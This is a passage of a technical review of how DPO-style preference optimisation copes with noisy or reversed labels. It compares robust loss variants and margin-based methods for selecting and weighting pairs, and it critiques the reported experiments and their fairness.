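−β′ log[average of σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a new setting, separate from β. In the gradient, each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divided by the batch average of that quantity. A pair whose label the policy finds improbable therefore loses influence relative to the rest of the batch. Take a batch of two pairs with margins of 2 and −2, and let β′ = 1. DPO's weights are 0.119 and 0.881. Dr. DPO multiplies the first by 1.76 and the second by 0.24, which makes both equal to 0.21.

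They are equal because, at β′ = 1, Dr. DPO minimises −log[average of σ(m)]. Within a batch, its gradient points in the same direction as the sigmoid loss's gradient and differs only in length. Wang and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as not fully noise-tolerant, which is true for most values of β′ and for small batches. But with β′ = 1 and very large batches, it tolerates random flips as well as the sigmoid loss does.

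UDPO also approaches the sigmoid loss as a approaches 1. The table shows each loss's weight relative to its value at m = 0.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| UDPO, a = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Four papers thus derive almost the same curve in different ways. Their losses all reduce the influence of labels that contradict what the policy has learned from other pairs. This helps when errors are random, because the policy learns mostly from correct labels, but it can do harm when errors share a pattern. If most labels favour long answers for the wrong reason, the correct labels that favour short ones end up with negative margins, and these losses reduce their influence.

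### IPO under random flips

IPO's squared loss isn't symmetric, but random flips scale its best log-ratio difference by the same factor for every pair. That difference is (2q − 1)/(2β), and 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), so the factor is 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, every difference shrinks by 40%, and the ratio between the differences for a strong and a weak preference stays the same. DPO's margins shrink unevenly, with the largest shrinking by the greatest proportion.

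Random flips therefore have the same average effect on IPO as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. A developer can reverse this effect by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, for example using 0.06 instead of 0.1 when ε = 0.2. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction also works for IPO. Applied there, it amounts to this change in β.

Near the start of training, when margins are small, the weights of rDPO and UDPO decline with h as DPO's would if β were 1 − 2ε times as large, while cDPO's decline as DPO's would if β were 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large. With ε = 0.2, these factors are 0.6 and 1.67. Comparing the losses at the same β therefore partly compares different strengths of the penalty, which matters for most of the experiments below.

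### What does the error bound for rDPO guarantee?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of the order of

√κ / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. The number κ is smaller when the starting policy's responses cover more of the relevant features, and γ is the smallest value that σ(m)σ(−m) can take over the allowed margins.

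The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that ε is known, below one half and the same for all pairs. It also assumes a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a network is trained. The features and parameters must be bounded, which also stops the rDPO loss from decreasing without limit, and the sampled pairs must cover every direction in the feature space. For a full neural network, the paper bounds only the error in the parameters, and that bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

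Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be very loose. If margins can reach 4, 1/γ is about 57, and if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000. The bound is most useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows with ε, but Im and Li found the same 1/(1 − 2ε)² growth for ordinary DPO. The bound therefore doesn't show that rDPO does better than DPO on the same noisy labels.

### The test on film reviews

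The clearest result in favour of rDPO comes from the film-review experiment with 40% reversed labels. The table shows the mean sentiment score of the reviews, from least to most positive, and the best margin for each loss when p = 1 and ε = 0.4.

| Loss | Best margin | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
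| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | no limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO trained on clean labels. The conditions suited it well, since the flips were random and the true rate was available. A sentiment classifier supplied the original labels, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so p = 1 is a fair description of the data.

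The final scores follow the order of the best margins almost exactly. cDPO and IPO, whose targets are closest to the reference model, scored lowest, and rDPO, which has no target, scored highest. Correcting the labels may therefore have helped mainly by letting the policy move further from the reference model, and DPO with a smaller β might have had much the same effect. The sentiment score also can't detect over-optimisation, since a policy that writes repetitive praise could still score 0.99.

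PPO with a separate reward model trained on the flipped labels gave final scores of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt in DPO. Even with PPO, the corrected loss did not quite reach the 0.99 that clean labels gave.

On Anthropic's dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown, the rDPO paper tried four values of ε for rDPO and chose 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on part of the test set. With rDPO, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model then rose by 51.2% over its starting point, against 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The cDPO run used the same ε, which may not have been the best value for cDPO.

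### UDPO and its rivals

In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a wider comparison, training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B for three epochs on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on Reddit summaries. They used GPT-5 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. Each cell gives the win rates in per cent with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed.

| Loss | Llama, dialogue | Llama, summaries | Qwen, dialogue | Qwen, summaries |
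|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |
| cDPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 | 72.8 / 70.1 / 59.3 | 67.2 / 60.5 / 51.9 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 | 71.7 / 68.7 / 63.3 | 82.1 / 78.9 / 67.1 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 | 78.8 / 72.9 / 68.1 | 84.3 / 72.4 / 70.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 | 80.2 / 77.7 / 68.2 | 82.9 / 80.1 / 70.5 |
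| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 | 83.4 / 81.2 / 73.0 | 84.6 / 83.0 / 71.3 |
| α-UDPO | 90.4 / 89.8 / 85.7 | 87.2 / 86.4 / 78.2 | 81.3 / 80.3 / 73.2 | 86.3 / 84.9 / 71.5 |

One of the two UDPO versions had the highest win rate in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was Llama on summaries with 40% reversed labels, where Dr. DPO won 82.9% of comparisons and α-UDPO won 78.2%. Averaged over Llama's six settings, the win rate was 71.4% for DPO, 85.3% for Dr. DPO, and 85.9% and 86.3% for the two UDPO versions. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1 to 1.6 points, so the ranking among the best losses is uncertain. Their lead over DPO on noisy labels is much larger than this error.

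The lead is also large when no labels are reversed. On Llama's summaries at 0%, DPO's win rate was 72% and the better losses reached about 86%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the data, which is possible, but the penalty for moving away from the reference may also contribute. They fixed β at 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries, and the largest gaps at 0% are on summaries, where the penalty was stronger. Except for IPO, all the losses that beat DPO there let the policy move further from the reference at the same β. cDPO, which allows less movement, did worse than DPO in 8 of the 12 settings. Running DPO with a range of β values would show how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

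On UltraFeedback with no added label flips, Dr. DPO scored only slightly higher than DPO (65.8 against 65.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), while UDPO reached 74.3 and IPO 72.7. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the dataset.

Wang and colleagues also tested label flips that were more likely when a reward model gave the two responses similar scores. With an average of 40% of labels flipped, the Qwen model's win rate was 68.0% with UDPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 56.4% with DPO. Errors on near-ties are comparatively mild, though, because confusing two almost equal answers does little harm. Labels from a judge who favours long answers would be a harder test.

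### Do other researchers find the same?

The next table shows how many percentage points rDPO and cDPO gained or lost relative to DPO in three papers that used them as baselines for a new method. Each range covers the models and datasets tested with added label flips.

| Test | rDPO, 0% reversed | rDPO, 40% reversed | cDPO, 0% reversed | cDPO, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | −3.6 to −0.6 | +0.5 to +10.8 | −14.3 to +1.1 | −23.8 to +7.8 |
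| Nishimori and colleagues | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.2 to −0.1 | −1.1 to +0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | +2.6 to +13.7 | +9.9 to +21.2 | −6.7 to −0.1 | −2.6 to +1.1 |

The results for rDPO range from a drop of nearly 4 points on data with no added flips to a gain of 21 points with 40% of labels reversed. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, which should have been ideal, but it scored the same as DPO. They trained for only one epoch, on 20,000 pairs, with β = 0.1. If the margins stayed small, the two losses differed mainly by a constant factor and should have given nearly identical results. Wang and colleagues trained for three epochs, which gave the margins more time to grow. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has varied only the length of training.

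The evidence on cDPO is more consistent, and mostly negative. Liang and colleagues remark that cDPO fully tolerates flipped labels only at ε = 0.5. At that setting, the margin that minimises the loss is zero for every pair, so the model learns nothing from the labels.

Symmetric losses did somewhat better than DPO in Nishimori and colleagues' test. With 40% of labels reversed, models trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, against 79.6% for DPO, and 60.7% against 55.5% on UltraFeedback. They also tested ROPO's loss without its other components. It came close to the sigmoid loss and beat it on the dialogues with no added flips. The sigmoid loss had a larger advantage over the logistic loss in a task where a network learned which of two handwritten digits is greater from 10,000 pairs over 100 epochs. With 40% of labels reversed, the network ranked 68.8%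 of new pairs correctly with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss. Training for 100 epochs on the same pairs gives a network far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than training for one.

Liang and colleagues' headline results are more dramatic, but they come from the full method. On Reddit summaries with 40% reversed labels, a Llama-2 model won 79.2% of comparisons with the chosen responses after ROPO and 35.2% after DPO. The paper also tests the loss on its own, with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

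| Method | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Full ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The altered loss alone lowered performance by 1.4 points when no added labels were flipped and raised it by 3.7 points when 40% were flipped. This trade-off is plausible because a loss that discounts surprising labels also reduces the influence of correct labels on difficult pairs.

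### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

In all four papers, the proposed method is the best or joint best overall. This can happen without unfairness, because researchers know their own method best and tend to choose tests that suit it. rDPO was almost perfect in the paper that introduced it but no better than DPO in another, so a win in the original paper is weak evidence for a method.

Wang and colleagues also tuned each loss separately at every flip rate, choosing from three candidate settings for most methods. DPO has no such setting apart from β, which they fixed. They describe a test set of 1,000 prompts but no separate validation set. If they picked the best of three results on the test prompts, this would raise the scores of every tuned method a little. The candidates for a were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to assumed flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, and they used these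 even on data with no added flips. α-UDPO worked best with the larger values, which suggests the gains come from limiting the influence of surprising labels rather than from an accurate estimate of ε.

A developer with only noisy labels would have to choose the setting another way. Accuracy on held-out noisy labels can help if the flips are random, because it equals ε + (1 − 2ε)a, where a is the accuracy on clean labels. The more accurate policy still scores higher on average, but at ε = 0.4 a 5-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 1 point, so the comparison needs many more labels. Held-out accuracy also measures only how well the implicit rewards rank pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of the policy's responses.

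Most of the win rates come from model judges. Wang and colleagues checked their model judge, GPT-5, against three people on 100 prompts, for Qwen on dialogue with 40% of the labels reversed. The people preferred DPO's responses to the starting model's 62.6% of the time, UDPO's 67.6% and α-UDPO's 69.0%. GPT-5 preferred them 62.0%, 71.0% and 68.0% of the time. Both sets of win rates are higher for UDPO and α-UDPO than for DPO, but with so few prompts a gap of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance.

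## Which preference pairs are worth training on?

The altered losses train on every pair and use the margin to weight each one. A developer can also choose pairs before training by scoring them with a model that has already learned some preferences. The scores are hard to interpret because a low margin can come from a wrong label or from a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet. DPO gives both kinds of pair a large weight.

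Suppose the scoring model's implicit rewards are right and random errors reverse a fraction ε of the labels. UDPO's weight includes the probability that a label is correct under these assumptions. The table gives the probability that the label is reversed, for two values of ε.

| Margin m | Chance of a reversed label, ε = 5% | Chance of a reversed label, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 74% | 93% |
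| −2 | 28% | 65% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3% |

At a margin of −2, just over a quarter of the labels are errors in the cleaner dataset and about two-thirds in the noisier one. The rest record real minority preferences. If the scoring model is imperfect, it may also have scored the pair wrongly, or the two responses may be so similar that training on them risks likelihood displacement.

### Small margins or large ones?

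Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank all pairs by margin and keep the lowest 10%. Their scoring model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after several rounds of DPO, and the reference is its checkpoint from before DPO. The margins are signed, so pairs that the scoring model orders against the label rank lowest and are selected first.

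Their reason is that the DPO weight σ(−m) grows as the margin m shrinks, so these pairs should produce larger gradients. This is true for the scoring model, but the model they then train starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5 on every pair, whatever its score.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion from nearly the same measurement. They split the dataset in half, train a copy of the model on each half with DPO, and compute each copy's DPO loss on the other half. A pair's difficulty is its average loss over three such splits, and they discard the most difficult pairs. A high loss means a low or negative margin, so the discarded pairs resemble the ones that Qi and colleagues keep. Gao, Li and colleagues also track when each pair's margin rises above 0.4 and stays there, and find that models learn the pairs in a similar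 order across runs.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour large margins, but they require two kinds. One is the difference between the scores that an external reward model gives the two responses. The other is the implicit margin of a small model after DPO on a sample of the data. They rescale each margin to a number between 0 and 1, treat it as the probability that the label is right, and combine the two as

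p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Two values of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a low margin from either source lowers a pair's rank. Deng and colleagues argue that label noise shrinks the learned margins, as random flips do, and that selecting large margins inflates them again. The two effects need not cancel exactly.

| Paper | Measure | Scoring model | Pairs kept | AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO on all pairs |
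|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin | A separate 8B model after DPO | Lowest 10% | 0 to 2.4 points higher |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | DPO loss on unseen pairs | Copies of the model to be trained | Easiest 50% | 9–16% higher |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins | A reward model and a small model after DPO | Highest 10% | 3 to 8 points higher |

### Sources of the disagreement

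Training on a subset is also shorter than training on the full dataset, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of which pairs were chosen. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a random 10% of the pairs gave a higher raw win rate than all of them on three of four datasets, as one would expect if the longer runs over-optimised. The random 10% is therefore the fairer baseline. Training on the lowest-margin pairs instead raised the win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 points after correction for answer length. With only 805 test prompts, any one of these differences could be due to chance, though all four favour the lowest-margin pairs.

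Label noise explains some of the rest. Training on the pairs that Qi and colleagues selected beat training on the full data by 2.4 points on the Skywork dataset but gained nothing on UltraFeedback, where an independent reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels. Gao, Li and colleagues found that discarding hard pairs improved results more on UltraFeedback than on a smaller, cleaner dataset, where they kept 60% of the pairs.

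Pairs with the very lowest margins look harmful even in Qi and colleagues' results. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, and measured how often the models ranked new pairs correctly. Accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest-margin 5% of pairs, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, 71.1% with the lowest 15% and 70.1% with all the data. The 5% subset contains about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that gave 73.3%, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the low accuracy. A concentration of wrong labels is a more plausible cause.

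Gao, Li and colleagues argue that noise is not the main problem with hard pairs, because performance did not recover when they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. But reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would leave 70% wrong. The test suggests that most hard pairs have correct labels, but many of the labels could still be wrong, and they ran the test on the cleaner dataset.

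Gao, Li and colleagues' alternative explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Either greater capacity or better scoring would produce this trend. If each model ranks the data with its own copies, a larger one may place more of the mislabelled pairs at the end of the ranking, so more of the other pairs can safely be kept. Model size can't explain the conflict with Qi and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model, because Gao, Li and colleagues' main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion.

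Qi and colleagues tested a version of the rival method from Gao, Li and colleagues, and after length correction it was no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. However, they kept only 10% of the pairs with it. They also describe it as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao, Li and colleagues use held-out loss.

The scoring method matters because the two kinds of margin measure different things. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins on UltraFeedback, while the implicit margins of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model agreed closely. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by how far the model's current implicit margin falls short of the external one, and reports better results than with existing selection measures.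 A large external margin suggests that the label is right, and a small implicit margin suggests that the model hasn't learned it yet. Deng and colleagues' rule would reject a pair with both properties. Qi and colleagues' rule would accept it, along with many pairs whose labels are wrong.

This resolves part of the conflict. A low implicit margin is a good reason to train on a pair only when independent evidence supports the label. That distinction doesn't explain why training on low-margin pairs beat training on random ones on all four of Qi and colleagues' datasets without any independent check of the labels.

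### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap between the two. Their analysis assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l. If a pair contains responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are then π_w(a)π_l(b) to π_w(b)π_l(a). Setting the margin equal to the logarithm of these odds gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

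π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is π_w, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. At ordinary values of β the limit is looser. With β = 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its probability relative to a response that is equally common in both rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The policy can therefore concentrate on the best of the chosen responses.

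The formula also treats the two distributions symmetrically, since doubling π_w(y) has the same effect as halving π_l(y). Pan and colleagues argue for an asymmetry on the grounds that two sets of rejected responses may differ only in texts that are rare among the chosen ones. The policy will seldom write those texts, whichever set it is trained on.

DPO can pair fixed chosen responses with rejected ones that the current policy generates during training. While all the weights are near 0.5, pushing down these rejected responses has no average effect, because the average of ∇log π over a policy's own responses is zero (the probabilities always sum to one). DPO then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning.

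They also state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. This can't hold exactly for a language model, because when both responses in a pair lose probability, unseen responses often gain it. Still, nothing in the loss directs probability towards good responses that aren't in the data.

In the main experiment, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. Pan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses, with three runs for each pairing. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

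| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, widening the reward gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 on another dataset added 0.8. A wide gap therefore helps a little by itself, but much of the benefit that developers attribute to it probably comes from the better chosen responses that usually accompany it.

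The source of the rejected responses had a larger effect than their quality. Using rejected responses from the model itself in 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points with the good chosen responses.

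On programming tasks, Cai and colleagues found that the source of the rejected solutions had the opposite effect. They kept the chosen solutions fixed and used only rejected solutions that failed a test, so the labels were reliable. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems after DPO with rejected solutions from a model of its own size, and 63.3% with rejected solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Among rejected solutions from the same generator, those less likely under the reference model also worked better. This is surprising because the squeezing effect should be worse for unlikely rejected responses. But random gibberish of the same length added little beyond fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, so the rejected text still has to resemble an attempt at the task.

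### Reversing labels and learning weights

A developer can discard a suspicious pair, reverse its label or reduce its weight. Qu, Li and Yuan describe PerpCorrect, a method that detects and corrects wrong labels using the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token, so it is high for text that the model was unlikely to write. If the responses in the worked example both had 50 tokens, their perplexities under the policy would be 3.2 and 3.7, so a label that favoured the second would look slightly suspect. The signal is imperfect because a fluent answer with a false claim can have a low perplexity.

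Reversing a label is riskier than dropping it, since a mistake turns a correct label into a wrong one. Under the assumptions of the first table, reversing corrects more labels than it spoils only when the margin is below −log[(1 − ε)/ε], where ε is the flip rate. That threshold is −1.39 for a flip rate of 20% and −2.94 for 5%.

PACMR-DPO, Qu, Li and Yuan's own method, learns a weight for each pair instead. Suppose labels that favour y₁ have weight g⁺ and labels that favour y₂ have weight g⁻. The average loss is then

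−q g⁺ log σ(m) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−m),

and its minimum is at

m* = log[q / (1 − q)] + log(g⁺ / g⁻).

The added term can cancel the effect of wrong labels. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, a flip rate of 20% lowered DPO's optimal margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Giving labels for y₁ about 3.2 times the weight of labels for y₂ restores the margin to about 2.20. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so halving both leaves the optimum for that pair unchanged. If a pair has only one label, weighting can help only through parameters shared with other pairs.

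The right ratio depends on p, which is unknown. PACMR-DPO therefore trains a small network to choose the weights from the two implicit rewards. To judge the weights without clean labels, it translates prompts into Chinese and back, then checks whether the policy still ranks the responses the same way. The network gives more weight to pairs whose updates make these rankings more consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a policy that always prefers the longer answer would pass the check.

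They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with randomly flipped preference labels. The table includes a version with the fixed weight σ(m). Multiplying this by DPO's weight gives σ(m)σ(−m), the weight of the sigmoid loss, so this version should behave much like Dr. DPO. The win rates are against ordinary DPO, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Data and flip rate | Mean weight, correct / reversed labels | Learned weight | Fixed weight | Dr. DPO |
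|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 / 0.33 | 61.6 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 / 0.39 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 / 0.41 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 / 0.39 | 65.1 | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 0.54 / 0.40 | 74.0 | 63.9 | 60.6 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 / 0.50 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

On summaries with 20% of labels reversed, the learned weights cut the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. On dialogue with 40% reversed, the share barely changed, from 40% to 39%. The method could still beat DPO there, winning 41% of comparisons, losing 17% and tying the rest, but separating correct from wrong labels can hardly be the reason. The weights work best when only a small minority of labels are wrong, and DPO without the weights also performs best in that case.

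### Selecting by expected improvement

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask which pair would most improve the policy if DPO trained on it. They work on imitating an individual user's writing, where no preference labels exist. For each prompt, a model generates ten candidates, and an external measure gives each a utility u. The task is to pick two as the chosen and rejected responses.

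As before, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. From this pair alone, one can estimate the direction that raises expected utility as u_w g_w + u_l g_l. DPO moves the parameters in the direction βσ(−m)(g_w − g_l). The inner product of the two approximates the gain in utility from one step. If both gradients have squared length C, it simplifies to

βσ(−m) · (C − g_w·g_l) · (u_w − u_l).

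Jin and colleagues assume that g_w·g_l is close to zero, which makes the middle factor the same for every pair. They choose the pair with the largest value of σ(−m)(u_w − u_l), computing m with a proxy model. This score requires no gradients, despite the method's name, but it is too high for pairs of similar responses, because their gradients overlap and make the middle factor small.

The factor σ(−m) favours pairs that the proxy model orders wrongly, although the paper in one place describes it as favouring confident preferences. Suppose one pair has a utility gap of 0.20 and a margin of −1, and another has a gap of 0.25 and a margin of 1. Their scores are 0.146 and 0.067, so the method selects the wrongly ordered pair. Selecting low-margin pairs is safer here than in a labelled dataset, because the utility determines the label. But if the utility is wrong, the factor amplifies its errors.

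The experiments used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's actual text, as both the utility and one of the test measures. On four datasets, selection by the utility gap alone scored 0.45, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.38, against 0.42, 0.46, 0.23 and 0.34 for the best earlier method on each. Including σ(−m) raised the scores by only 0.0004 to 0.013, so nearly all the benefit came from the external utility. The results don't show whether readers would prefer the texts.

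One baseline complicates Pan and colleagues' conclusion. It used the user's actual text as the chosen response, which is the best possible by this measure, and a random sample from the base model as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs made the fine-tuned model it started from worse on three of the four datasets, so a good chosen response is evidently not enough when the rejected one is a poor match for it.

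### Graded preferences and ties

Many datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred a response, but the standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. The offset loss requires a larger margin for a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(m − δ), with gradient weight σ(δ − m),

where the offset δ grows with the strength of the preference. At the start of training, a pair with δ = 0 has a weight of 0.5 and a pair with δ = 2 has a weight of 0.88, so pairs no longer begin equal. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches δ.

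The loss keeps pushing the responses apart after the margin passes the offset, so an offset does not act as a target. It also exaggerates the preference when judges disagree. If 90% of labels favour y₁, giving every label an offset of 2 raises the margin that minimises the loss from 2.20 to 4.08. A developer who wants a finite target can instead convert each grade into a probability t and weight the gradient by t − σ(m). With t = 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.9 for "much better", the weight reaches zero at margins of 0.41 and 2.20. Both approaches need a way to turn verbal grades into numbers, and a wrong label with a large offset does more damage early in training than one without. Offsets therefore make most sense if strong preferences are also more reliable, which is what the small study that repeated the same comparisons after three days suggests.

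For ties, Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with older models that include a third outcome. In the one by Rao and Kupper, y₁ wins with probability σ(m − a), y₂ wins with probability σ(−m − a), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. The positive constant a sets how common ties are. With a = 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. A clear win then has the offset loss with δ = a, and the loss for a tie is, up to a constant,

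−log σ(m − a) − log σ(−m − a).

A tie thus counts as one win for each response. Its push on the margin m is σ(a − m) − σ(a + m), which is zero at m = 0 and otherwise moves the margin towards zero. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs hurt ordinary DPO but not the losses that model ties. This suggests that developers who discard near-ties could keep them if they used such a loss.

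### What filtering loses

Removing labels changes the preferences recorded in the remaining data. Suppose 60% of judges prefer y₁ and a filter removes half of the labels for y₂ because their margins are low. The remaining labels favour y₁ by three to one, and the best margin rises from 0.41 to 1.10. If the filter removes all the labels for y₂, there is no finite best margin. In PACMR-DPO's formula, filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1, so it adds the same log(g⁺/g⁻) to the margin. This corrects the margin if the removed labels were errors, but otherwise it discards a real minority preference.

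Filtering, like the altered losses, can strengthen a bias that most labels share. In the earlier example of judges biased towards long answers, removing half of the correct labels would move the best margin from −0.41 to −1.10. Deng and colleagues require two sources to agree, but this protects against the problem only if the sources make different mistakes, an assumption their formula relies on.

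Filters also remove correct labels on difficult pairs. If at most half of the hardest 40% of pairs in Gao, Li and colleagues' test were mislabelled, discarding that group would remove correctly labelled pairs making up at least 20% of the dataset. A larger model may learn most from those pairs.

A small subset may also contain too few examples of some tasks. On the Skywork data, Qi and colleagues' reward model trained on the lowest-margin 10% scored 77.9% on difficult chat comparisons, against 68.9% with the full data. On reasoning it scored 61.4%, against 83.5%, a drop that a developer who checked only a chat benchmark would have missed. A model trained on a random 10% scored almost as low on reasoning (63.4%), so the subset's size probably contributed more to the drop than the selection rule did.
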